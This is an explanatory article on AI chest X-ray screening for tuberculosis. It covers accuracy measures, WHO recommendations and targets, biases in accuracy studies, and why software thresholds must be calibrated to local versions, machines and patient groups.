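# When benchmark accuracy fails to predict real-world benefit: evidence from AI screening for tuberculosis

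## How AI screening for tuberculosis works, and what can be measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for tuberculosis (TB) is software that reads a chest X-ray and scores how likely it is to show the disease. In accuracy studies it performs about as well as human readers, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it since 2021. A few trials have also followed patients after the X-ray. In these trials, more people started treatment, or started it sooner, but researchers could not measure any fall in deaths. This is partly because of what happens to patients after the software gives its score, and partly because trials can miss small effects.

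Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that mostly attacks the lungs and spreads through the air. Antibiotics cure most cases, yet it kills more people than any other single infectious agent. The latest global estimates, summarised by Smith (2026) in *WHO report*, are that 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025 and 1.13 million died. About 90% of people who started treatment in 2024 for a strain that responds to the standard drugs completed it successfully. Finding patients is harder, and health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million people in 2025, or 79% of the estimated total. Some of the other 2.2 million or so were diagnosed but not counted in the official figures, so fewer than that went undiagnosed. Thirty countries have 88% of the cases, and India alone has about a quarter, according to Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*.

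A cough lasting over two weeks is the most common reason for sending someone for a TB test, but more than 80% of people with TB report no such cough, and more than 60% report no cough at all (*Bridging the analog divide*, 2026). An X-ray can show changes in the lungs before symptoms appear. In 2022 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières began screening with X-rays and CAD in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) reported that the charity had screened over 20,000 people there and confirmed TB in nearly 5% of them. More than 60% of those cases had reported no symptoms.

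Where TB is common, few people are trained to read these X-rays. High-income countries average 93 radiologists per million people and low-income countries one, according to *Closing the Cancer Imaging Gap with Pragmatic Innovation* (2025). *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* found 15 registered radiologists in the country, one of the richer ones in its region, and four of them worked in the public sector. Radiologists also tend to be concentrated in cities. In Kenya, 74% of people live in rural areas, but 76% of radiologists work in urban ones, according to *Programmes for pathology*. In South Africa, a report on an X-ray can take up to ten days, and most X-rays never get one, according to *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (2026). General practitioners and other staff without radiology training often read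 the images instead. According to the WHO guideline, the human readers in accuracy studies may be better than the ones patients would actually get, in which case those studies understate what CAD could add.

### One screening visit

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at a primary care clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The researchers assigned 497 adults with a cough to a group that received CAD screening and an offer of HIV testing, and they recorded figures at each step of the visit.

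The visit began with a single digital chest X-ray, which 448 of the 497 people had. A computer at the clinic then ran the image through CAD4TB, a product of the Dutch company Delft Imaging, which gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of TB. Min and colleagues point out that scores differ between manufacturers, and even between versions of one product. A score has practical meaning only once somebody sets a threshold above which a person goes on to a confirmatory test.

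In Blantyre, the researchers set the threshold at 45, based on pilot studies and discussions with the developer. Of the 448 people, 305 (68%) scored at or above it. The clinic asked them for sputum, which is mucus coughed up from the lungs, and tested it with Xpert, a family of molecular tests that detect the genetic material of the TB bacterium. Of the 279 people who completed the test, 12 had TB, and all 12 started treatment. The yield of the screening, meaning the number of screened people in whom staff confirmed the disease, was therefore 12.

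Patients with a low score or a negative Xpert result went to the ordinary waiting area to see the clinic's own staff. A radiologist also read the X-rays remotely, and the team telephoned people with abnormal findings. This was a sensible precaution because a patient whose lungs show no TB may still have another lung problem, and WHO had no data on how well CAD tells one lung disease from another.

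Xpert could in principle replace the X-ray, but up to 60% of adults who visit a primary care clinic may have some symptom that fits TB. MacPherson and colleagues warn that testing all of them with Xpert could quickly overwhelm a clinic and its budget. CAD is meant to reduce the number of people who need this expensive test.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

To judge how well CAD shortens that queue, researchers need to know who has TB. They treat one test or definition, called the reference standard, as the truth. This is usually a sputum culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria, or a molecular test such as Xpert. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom CAD flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it clears.

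Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. If a programme lowers it, CAD flags more of the people who have TB and also more of those who do not, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A threshold of zero would catch every case by flagging everybody, which is why a sensitivity figure on its own is close to meaningless. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025), a study of clinics around the Chinese city of Yichang, CAD re-read old X-rays from 93,319 patients. The software flagged 229 of the 273 patients with confirmed TB, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged 70. A comparison also needs to count how many of the other 93,046 patients each flagged.

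A third measure, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the disease. This is the measure patients and clinics notice, and it depends heavily on how common TB is among the people screened. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom have TB, at a threshold that gives 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

- 500 people have TB. CAD flags 450 of them and misses 50.
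- 99,500 people do not have TB. CAD clears 69,650 of them and flags 29,850.
- In all, CAD flags 30,300 people, and 450 of them have TB. The positive predictive value is 450 ÷ 30,300, or about 1.5%.

So more than 98 of every 100 flags are false, even though the software catches nine in ten cases. The screening is still useful because someone with a flag is three times as likely to have TB as the average person in the group, and the programme needs 30,300 sputum tests instead of the 100,000 required to test everyone. But it needs staff, test cartridges and money for those 30,300 tests, and it will tell nearly 30,000 people without TB that they need one.

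The same example shows why a single figure for "accuracy" can mislead. CAD classifies 70,100 of the 100,000 people correctly. A program that marked every X-ray as negative would classify 99,500 correctly but would miss everyone who has tuberculosis.

The calculation works for any group. If *p* is the share of people who have TB,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

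With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90% and 70%, the results for 100,000 people change as follows.

| Share with TB | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 29,850 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 28,500 | 13.6% |
| 15% | 13,500 | 25,500 | 34.6% |

A false positive is defined by the reference standard, and a person counted as one is not always healthy. In *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 10,986 people in Zambia and South Africa. The survey team asked for sputum from anyone who had symptoms or a CAD score of 40 or more. Among these people, 333 had a high score of at least 70, and 254 of the 333 had no laboratory-confirmed TB. The researchers followed up 162 of them after a median of nine months. About two thirds had had TB in the past, which can scar the lungs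 permanently and may well have produced the high score. Ten had developed TB since the survey. Some of these ten may already have had very early disease when their laboratory tests came back negative, but the study could not confirm this.

### Screening and triage

The rows of the table correspond roughly to two uses of CAD. Screening tests people who have not sought care, for instance by driving an X-ray van into a neighbourhood. Triage sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. WHO puts the share with TB below 5% in screening and at 10–20% in triage. The share in screening can be much lower than 5%, and Ruperez and colleagues note that proposals for screening whole communities start at an estimated prevalence of 0.5%.

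WHO gives two more reasons to keep the uses apart. People who feel well tend to have earlier disease, which looks different on an X-ray, so a threshold that works in a clinic may have a different sensitivity among people screened outside it. The ethics also differ, because someone who comes to a clinic feeling ill is owed an explanation of what is wrong, and a result of "probably not TB" does not provide one.

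Prevalence in real clinics can fall outside these ranges. The Blantyre trial was a triage setting because every participant had come to the clinic with a cough, but staff confirmed TB at the first visit in 12 of the 448 people with an X-ray, or under 3%. In Yichang, where the study also treated CAD as a triage tool, the confirmed share was 0.3%. Both figures may be too low, because not everybody had a sputum test. Even so, a clinic manager who assumed a prevalence of 15% and expected one flag in three to be right would have overestimated both at either site.

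### Six levels of evidence

All the measures so far assess whether a reading is correct. Clinical utility is whether using the test improves patients' health. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) arranged the evidence for an imaging test in six levels, from the correctness of readings to clinical utility. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it.

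Level 1 is technical quality, which for CAD starts with the X-ray itself. Min and colleagues found that the software has difficulty recognising a poor image and may then give an unreliable score. They also note that the portable machines that make screening possible in remote places take worse images than fixed ones. Many clinics still print X-rays on film, and *Bridging the analog divide* tests whether CAD can handle printed films as well as digital images.

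Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, which for CAD means sensitivity and specificity against a sputum test. A capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scored answers that developers use to measure what an AI model can do, also belongs at this level. Its answer key is the reference standard, and its score is how often the model's output agrees with that key.

Level 3 concerns whether the result changes what the clinician thinks. A nurse who had attributed a cough to bronchitis might suspect TB after seeing a high CAD score. Researchers usually study this by comparing the same readers' judgements with and without the software. The Blantyre protocol partly bypassed clinicians' judgement, because a score of 45 led to a sputum test whatever anyone at the clinic believed. Staff still had to decide what to do when a patient had a high score and a negative Xpert result.

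Level 4 concerns the patient's treatment. MacPherson and colleagues used a level 4 measure, the number of days until a patient started TB treatment, as the main outcome of their trial. A correct flag has no effect at this level if the clinic would have started the same treatment on the same day without it.

Level 5 is the patient's health, which the Blantyre team measured by recording deaths and quality of life at 56 days. From this level on, the new tool should be compared with usual care, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without it. Level 2 studies often compare CAD with a radiologist, but a patient in a clinic without a radiologist would have got something else, perhaps a hurried look by a clinical officer or a sputum test based on the cough alone. Matching an expert reader's accuracy therefore doesn't determine the size of the benefit, which could be large where usual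 care misses most cases and close to nothing where staff would have found the same people anyway.

Level 6 is the benefit to society, taking cost into account. The combined HIV and TB screening in Blantyre cost an extra US$19.92 per person, and the researchers compared that with the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that weights each year of life by how healthy it is. This comparison can help a health ministry judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

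Most research on medical imaging reaches only the lower levels of this scale. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, observe that radiologists commonly treat accuracy as a stand-in for patient outcomes and assume that the benefit follows. They think this assumption is often wrong. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorted the published evidence for 173 AI products on the European market by level. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% dealt with accuracy and about 24% with level 3 or above, much the same share as in 2020. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence. Chest imaging, which includes CAD for TB, had more products with evidence above level 2 than any other specialty.

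## What the accuracy studies tested and found

In accuracy studies of CAD, researchers collect chest X-rays from people whose TB status they know from other tests. They run every image through the software and check how well the scores separate people with TB from those without it. Nobody has to treat a patient, and the X-rays may be years old.

Accuracy results depend heavily on the library of X-rays used for testing. In its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, which explains its 2021 decision on CAD, WHO asked for X-rays from people representative of the intended use. A library for testing a screening tool should therefore not consist of hospital patients' X-rays. WHO also considered it essential that developers have no access to the images. Software can do very well on X-rays its developers used for training and much worse on new ones, and a test on the training images would not reveal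 the difference.

*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from five studies that looked for TB in South African communities. Under its reference standard, people counted as having TB if either Xpert Ultra or a sputum culture was positive, and as free of it only if both were negative.

Because sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, researchers plot the sensitivity at every threshold against the share of people without TB whom the software flags. This plot is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scott and colleagues found an AUC of 0.83 for version 7 of CAD4TB, so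 the person with TB would score higher in about 83 of 100 such pairs.

A clinic has to use one threshold at a time, though, and the AUC includes thresholds that no TB programme would choose, such as those that miss half the cases. Most CAD studies therefore also report the specificity at the threshold where sensitivity is 90%. This allows a fair comparison between products that score on different scales, because each finds the same share of cases and the specificity shows how many needless sputum tests it would cause. But researchers find that threshold when they already know who has TB, whereas a clinic manager has to choose one without knowing, and its sensitivity may be well away from 90%.

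### WHO's decisions in 2021 and 2025

Before its 2021 recommendation, WHO searched for independent evaluations that met its conditions and found three. All three tested the same products: CAD4TB version 6, qXR version 2 from the Indian company Qure.ai, and INSIGHT CXR from the South Korean company Lunit. By January 2020, no other product had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European rules. The expert panel saw the results without the brand names.

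The evaluations took place in different populations and settings, and WHO could not pool them into a single estimate because of methodological problems. The panel instead received one range of results for CAD and another for the human readers in the same studies. Both sets of results varied considerably from place to place, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The panel concluded that there was little difference between the software and the human readers.

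Overlapping ranges are fairly weak evidence that the software and radiologists are equally accurate. Suppose the software had a specificity of 30% in one country and 60% in another, while radiologists with the same sensitivity had 35% and 65%. The ranges would mostly overlap, even though the radiologists did better in both countries. WHO (2021) made its recommendation conditional, rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and said that programmes "may" use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation applies to ordinary digital frontal X-rays. Since the panel looked only at laboratory-confirmed TB, the recommendation may not hold for TB outside the lungs or for cases that doctors diagnose without a positive test.

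WHO's recommendation covers the three brands and any other product that performs no worse in independent tests. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit in Geneva, runs a platform for such tests. The platform holds anonymised X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, along with clinical findings, laboratory results and expert readings, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review.

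In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND tested it. An advisory group considered the results in January 2025, and in June WHO approved six products. According to WHO's announcement, republished by the European AIDS Treatment Group as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a new round was necessary because the original three products had new versions and many other brands had come on the market. WHO still did not recommend CAD for children under 15, and it reminded programmes that anyone the software flags needs a confirmatory test before treatment. FIND's report, an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), presents separate results for community screening and health facilities.

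Under the 2021 rule, a new product qualifies by matching older products, which had qualified by matching human readers. Neither comparison requires a particular specificity, so a product could pass both in a population where software and radiologists raise false alarms for most healthy people.

### The accuracy targets

WHO sets fixed accuracy targets in its target product profiles, which tell developers what tests it would like to have. The 2014 profile called for a triage test with at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and researchers have measured CAD against those figures ever since. In August 2025, WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* replaced them with targets for three types of test.

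| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single test with high sensitivity and high specificity | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| High-sensitivity test combined with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Single test with moderate sensitivity and very high specificity | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

The 2014 target dates from when screening concentrated on smaller, high-risk groups. Countries now want to screen whole communities, where TB is rarer. WHO decided what a screening programme should achieve, then calculated the accuracy it would need. About 5% of people sent for a confirmatory test should have TB, because researchers have evaluated those tests in groups with roughly that share. The programme as a whole should find at least 60% of all cases, or 50% with the minimum version of the moderate-sensitivity test. The minimum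 figures apply where 1% of people have TB, and the optimal figures where as few as 0.25% do.

The old target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity falls short where only 1% of people have TB. Among 10,000 people, a test that meets this target flags 90 of the 100 with TB and 2,970 without it, so 2.9% of those flagged have the disease. Raising specificity to 80% reduces the false flags to 1,980 and increases the share with TB to 4.3%, close to the 5% WHO wanted.

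WHO's model also covers the confirmatory test. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have TB, about 200 go on to confirmatory testing if the single high-accuracy test performs at its minimum standard, including 9 of the 10 with TB. The confirmatory test then leads to 12 TB diagnoses, only 8 of them correct. Confirmatory tests rarely give false positives, but when nearly everyone tested is healthy, a few false positives can make up a third of the diagnoses.

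WHO's target allows a test to miss 40% of cases because WHO wants one that is cheap and simple enough to use in places that existing tools do not reach. If usual care in a remote district finds almost nobody with tuberculosis, a test that catches 60% of cases could do more good than a more accurate test that is not available there.

The 2025 document also drops the word "triage" and treats everything as screening. In it, WHO says that people with signs or symptoms of TB should go straight to diagnostic testing, without a screening test first. However, CAD has met the old target mainly in this group. WHO still recommends CAD for triage, and a clinic that cannot afford an Xpert test for everyone with a cough still needs a way to choose whom to test.

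### Results in clinics and in communities

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, May 2026), the broadest recent test of CAD in such patients, compared seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 adults. All had come to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam after coughing for at least two weeks. Their median age was 41, about 13% had HIV, and 21% had had TB before.

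At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity (95% confidence interval 71.9% to 75.1%). CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR met the 2014 target of 70%, while DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify did not. Among 1,000 people without TB, using the best product would lead to 265 needless sputum tests, compared with 691 for the worst. A health ministry told that "CAD" meets the target therefore still needs to check which product it is buying. No product reached WHO's current target of 80% for a single screening test, although that target is for screening in general and these patients all had a cough.

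*Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* reported slightly lower accuracy among 1,392 adults at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa. All had at least one of the four main TB symptoms, and nearly half had HIV. At 90% sensitivity, version 7 of CAD4TB had a specificity of 68.2% (confidence interval 65.4% to 71.0%), so it may or may not meet the old target. It detected TB about as well as an expert radiologist and far better than a blood test for C-reactive protein, a general sign of inflammation. The blood test had a specificity of 38.2% at the same sensitivity.

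CAD did much worse outside clinics. Scott and colleagues tested the same version of CAD4TB on 501 people with TB and 938 without it, all from the community studies in South Africa. Its specificity was 44.9% at 90% sensitivity and rose only to 54.1% at 85% sensitivity. One reason is that disease in the community tends to be less advanced. The AUC was 0.79 among people without symptoms and 0.85 among people with them.

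In the five studies, 2.6% of participants had TB. At that rate, 26 people in a group of 1,000 would have the disease. CAD with 90% sensitivity and 44.9% specificity would flag about 23 of them and 537 people without TB, so the programme would need 560 sputum tests. With the 73.5% specificity that Worodria and colleagues measured in clinics, it would need about 281.

Even so, CAD could be worth using in these communities. Scott and colleagues estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test would cost US$4,698 for each person found and started on treatment. Using CAD first and testing only the people it flagged would cost US$2,207–3,745, depending on the threshold, but would find fewer of the cases (40–59% compared with 65%). A programme with a fixed budget might accept that because it could use the savings to screen more people.

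Accuracy also varies between products when they are used in community surveys. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 participants in a South African survey. Lunit's product and one called Nexus had AUCs near 0.9, while three others had AUCs below 0.8.

### How an accuracy figure can mislead

Both of these South African community studies used a case–control design, in which researchers decide how many people with and without the disease to include. The sample of 774 had exactly one person with TB for every two without. This design can provide more cases from a much smaller study, as the sample sizes in WHO (2024), a draft of technical requirements for CAD manufacturers, show. If a manufacturer tests its product on everyone in a screened population where 2% have TB, WHO recommends more than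 15,350 participants, which would give only about 307 cases. For a case–control study, it recommends at least 760 cases and more than 1,500 controls.

The drawback is that the share of people with TB in the sample is artificial. It was 35% in the analysis by Scott and colleagues, against 2.6% among everyone who had enrolled. At 90% sensitivity, 47% of the people whom CAD flagged in the sample had TB. Among everyone who enrolled, the figure would be about 4%. The artificial share doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity, provided the cases and controls are typical of their groups. If researchers take their cases from a hospital ward and their controls from healthy volunteers, the software only has to tell very sick lungs from healthy ones. The review in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that datasets with extra cases, or datasets that vendors put together,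 may overstate accuracy for similar reasons. Scott and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their controls at random from the same five studies as their cases.

The reference standard can also be wrong. Sputum tests miss some people with TB, and WHO notes that many people in a screening programme cannot cough up sputum. When CAD correctly flags someone whose sputum test missed the disease, the result counts as a false positive, which makes the measured specificity too low.

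Other reference standards can make the software look too good. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, ran software on 38,961 X-rays that a mobile screening programme had taken between 2005 and 2010. They counted 87 people as having TB because the health authorities had been notified that they had active disease. Anyone whose TB went unnoticed counted as healthy, so if the screening staff and the software both missed the same case, the study would record a correct negative result. In its draft, WHO asks manufacturers to use both laboratory results and a clinical definition of TB, and to justify any alternative. One alternative it mentions is the output of another CAD product, but a product tested that way could get a perfect score by repeating the other product's mistakes.

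Two of the five studies that Scott and colleagues pooled saved money by collecting sputum only from participants who had symptoms or whose X-ray a human reader or CAD had judged abnormal. People with TB who had no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray were never tested, so they could not be counted as cases that CAD had missed.

The sensitivity calculated for the same software and patients can vary widely depending on who gives sputum. Suppose 20 people in a group have TB and CAD flags 14 of them. Two of the other six have a cough. If everyone gives sputum, the researchers find all 20 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 70%. If only people with a flag or a cough give sputum, they find 16 cases, 14 of which CAD flagged, and calculate a sensitivity of 88%. If only people with a flag give sputum, the calculated sensitivity is always 100%, because the researchers can't find any cases that CAD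 missed.

A study can underestimate specificity when most people with normal X-rays have no sputum result, because researchers usually leave out people without one. The people without TB who remain in the analysis disproportionately have abnormal X-rays, which CAD is more likely to flag. The specificity of 44.9% in the South African communities may therefore be too low, and the sensitivity of 90% too high.

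The way participants were selected could also explain some odd results from the screening of migrants. In *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, specificity at 90% sensitivity was 54.5% for Lunit's product, 32.4% for qXR and 23.0% for CAD4TB. Expert radiologists reading the same X-rays had a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 13.7%, so they flagged 86% of the people without TB. A screening service could hardly work that way, so most of the people in the sample had probably given sputum because their X-rays already looked suspicious. At the radiologists' level of sensitivity, Lunit's product had a specificity of 15.8%, so it did at least as well as the experts. These figures support the claim that the software matches expert readers, but a programme manager could learn very little from them about how many migrants it would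 flag.

Finally, researchers sometimes present a re-reading of old X-rays as evidence of how CAD performs in the real world. The images may come from ordinary clinics, as they did in the Yichang study, where CAD flagged 159 more of the confirmed cases than the radiologists had. All the confirmed cases had already been diagnosed, so this does not mean that CAD would have found 159 more patients. CAD might have brought some of those diagnoses forward, possibly by weeks, which would be valuable. But a re-reading cannot show how often that would have happened, because every decision about these patients came before the software gave its score. It also cannot show whether staff would have acted on a flag, or whether the patients would have stayed for a sputum test.

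WHO partly recognises the gap. In the draft, it asks manufacturers to consider at least one field study in low- or middle-income countries, with the staff who would use the product. The study should cover usability from recruitment to the decision to treat, but it does not have to follow patients prospectively.

### Prequalification

The draft is part of WHO's prequalification programme, through which WHO checks that medical products are safe and perform as they should. In 2026 WHO opened a pilot of the programme to CAD software for TB, according to its *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. A product is eligible only if WHO's TB department has already endorsed it through a policy assessment. The six approvals of June 2025 came from such an assessment, so a good result on FIND's platform is in effect required for entry.

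In the February 2024 draft, WHO asks for stricter comparisons than the overlapping ranges it had to rely on in 2021. The manufacturer must compare its product with a panel of at least three trained radiologists. Both should read X-rays of the same people, and the study should be large enough to detect a meaningful difference between them. This would make it much easier to spot a product that did slightly worse than radiologists everywhere.

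The draft requirements cover only the reading of the X-ray. WHO states that they "do not extend to the demonstration of clinical utility", and that showing it would take separate studies. It makes programme managers and health ministries responsible for those studies, and considers the results when it writes or updates its guidelines. This division is reasonable because the benefit to patients depends on what a country's clinics do after the software flags an X-ray, and a software company has little control over that. But it also means that a manufacturer can meet every requirement without evidence that any patient benefited.

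## Why the same software performs differently from place to place

CAD scores rank X-rays from least to most suspicious, but each manufacturer sets its own scale. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) ran 12 products on the same 1,032 X-rays from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. The threshold needed to match an expert reader's sensitivity of 95.5% was 3 for Lunit's product, 44 for qXR, 47 for CAD4TB and 83 for a Chinese product called JF CXR-1. Specificity at these thresholds was between 39% and 49%, so the four performed roughly equally well. But someone with a score of 50 would get a sputum test under the first three products and not under the fourth.

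Even within a single product, the meaning of a score depends on the software version, the X-ray machine and the people who come for screening.

### Software versions and X-ray machines

In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people who had attended a mobile screening camp in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed TB. The AUCs were nearly the same (0.78, 0.79 and 0.80), but a threshold of 40 had very different effects across versions.

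| CAD4TB version | People sent for a sputum test | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would miss three times as many cases. Staff might not notice, because the visible changes would look like improvements. The laboratory would run less than a quarter as many tests, and a larger share of them would come back positive.

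An update can also raise scores. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes a new version of Lunit's product that raised the median score on the same X-rays from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A new threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but the new version was then not significantly more specific than the old one. Fehr and colleagues say that manufacturers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, so a programme cannot easily tell which updates call for a new threshold. They want regulators to make companies disclose this.

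The X-ray machine matters too. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the threshold at which version 7 of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity on different machines. Within one national survey in Lesotho, it was 7 on one machine, 26 on another from the same manufacturer and 39 on a third. These figures are rough. Only 17 people with TB were X-rayed on the third machine, so one or two low scores could move its threshold a long way, and the people X-rayed on each machine may have differed as well. But the problem also turned up in TB TRIAGE+, a community trial in South Africa and Lesotho. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had to reset the thresholds to suit the machines, and then flagged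 9.3% of people in South Africa and 30.2% in Lesotho.

If an X-ray machine shifts every score up or down, a new threshold solves the problem. But sometimes the machine makes it harder for the software to tell sick lungs from healthy ones, and then no threshold will help. Codlin and colleagues had X-rays from two machines, and two of the seven best products had a significantly lower AUC on one of them, although the makers of all seven had said their software worked with any machine.

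### Differences between patients

Differences between patients can also shift the software's scores or make them worse at separating people with TB from people without it. Scars from earlier TB do both. Chen and colleagues report that two products, at a sensitivity near 90%, cleared about 60% of TB-free people who had never had the disease, but only 22–24% of TB-free people who had. More than three quarters of the second group would therefore be sent for a needless sputum test.

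A higher threshold for people with past TB cannot fully separate new disease from old scars, because the scores overlap. In data from South Africa and Lesotho, Nzimande and colleagues found that CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 38 in people with past TB, compared with 16 in people without it. But specificity in the group with past TB did not reach 70% until the threshold was 61, where the software would miss many more cases. The AUC was 0.76 in this group, compared with 0.89 in people without past TB.

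Age has a similar effect, since lung damage accumulates over a lifetime. In the same data, a threshold of 19 gave 90% sensitivity in both people under 35 and those aged 60 or over. Specificity reached 70% at a threshold of 12 in the younger group but only at 38 in the older one. A programme that used 19 for everybody would find the same share of cases in both groups but would give older people far more needless tests.

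The main worry with HIV is missed cases, because TB can look less typical on an X-ray when HIV has badly weakened the immune system. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of patient records in which the sensitivity of CAD4TB and qXR was 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV, after adjustment for other differences. The same analysis found no clear difference for Lunit's product. However, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, an earlier paper on the South African screening camp, reports that HIV status made no difference to CAD4TB.

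Nzimande and colleagues found that CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 29 in people with HIV, compared with 9 in people without it. This difference may have more to do with where participants were recruited than with HIV. The data combined a household survey with a study of clinic patients, nearly half of whom had HIV. The clinic patients had symptoms, so they probably had more advanced TB, which is easier to see on an X-ray. Among them, a threshold of 27 gave 90% sensitivity, compared with 16 in the household survey.

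Differences in how far the disease has progressed probably explain much of the gap between clinics and communities. In the pooled analysis, sensitivity was 12 to 17 points lower for people whose sputum contained too few bacteria to see under a microscope. At the South African camp, 78.8% of the people with TB had no symptoms, and a radiologist judged 19 of the 99 X-rays normal. A programme could catch some of these cases by lowering its threshold, but an X-ray with hardly any sign of disease will score close to a healthy person's.

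The people without TB also affect the results. Among hospital patients in Lima, many of whom probably had other lung diseases, qXR's sensitivity remained about 91%, but its specificity was only 32–44%, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Choosing a threshold

A programme can choose a threshold by deciding what share of TB cases it should find and looking up the score that achieves it. Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022) did this in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, using version 6 of CAD4TB and 61,848 X-rays from Kenya's 2016 prevalence survey, which measured how common TB was in a random sample of the population. The survey team had collected sputum from 14.5% of the people X-rayed, mainly those with a long-lasting cough or an X-ray that looked suspicious to a clinical officer, and had confirmed 298 cases. The researchers used a statistical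 model to estimate how many of the others had TB.

The table applies their estimates to 100,000 people, 568 of whom have TB, as in the model.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sputum tests | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 98.3% | 70.0% | 30,400 | 10 |
| 53 | 96.2% | 80.0% | 20,400 | 22 |
| 55 | 95.0% | 83.2% | 17,200 | 28 |
| 61 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 10,100 | 57 |

Raising the threshold saves tests but misses cases, and each further increase saves fewer tests per missed case. Going from 47 to 53 saves about 830 tests for every extra case the programme misses, while going from 55 to 61 saves only about 250. Whether that is still worthwhile depends on what else the programme could do with the tests. If 250 tests in the next district would find two people with TB, the higher threshold finds more cases overall.

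These results are far better than the 44.9% specificity at 90% sensitivity in the South African community studies. One likely reason is that Mungai and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, including the large majority with normal X-rays, who are easy to rule out. But the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about people who never gave sputum. Its estimate of the clinical officers' sensitivity ranged from 24% to 66%, which shows how uncertain the number of undetected cases was. The thresholds are also out of date because this version of CAD4TB is no longer sold.

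A programme with no confirmed cases to work from can choose a referral rate instead. It decides what share of people to send for a sputum test, perhaps the share its radiologists have been sending, and sets the threshold to match. This requires only a batch of X-rays and their scores.

Testing capacity often limits the choice of threshold. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes a project in Nigeria that began with a CAD4TB threshold of 40, which flagged 41% of people. Including people referred for a long-lasting cough, an average of 96 people a day needed a test, but the project's two machines could run only 32 tests a day. The team had to test more than 35% of the samples elsewhere or later than planned.

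### Why local calibration is hard

A threshold that suits one setting may not suit another, so WHO advises programmes to calibrate CAD locally and has published a toolkit for doing so, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as the most rigorous but notes that it requires a full research study, which may be beyond some programmes.

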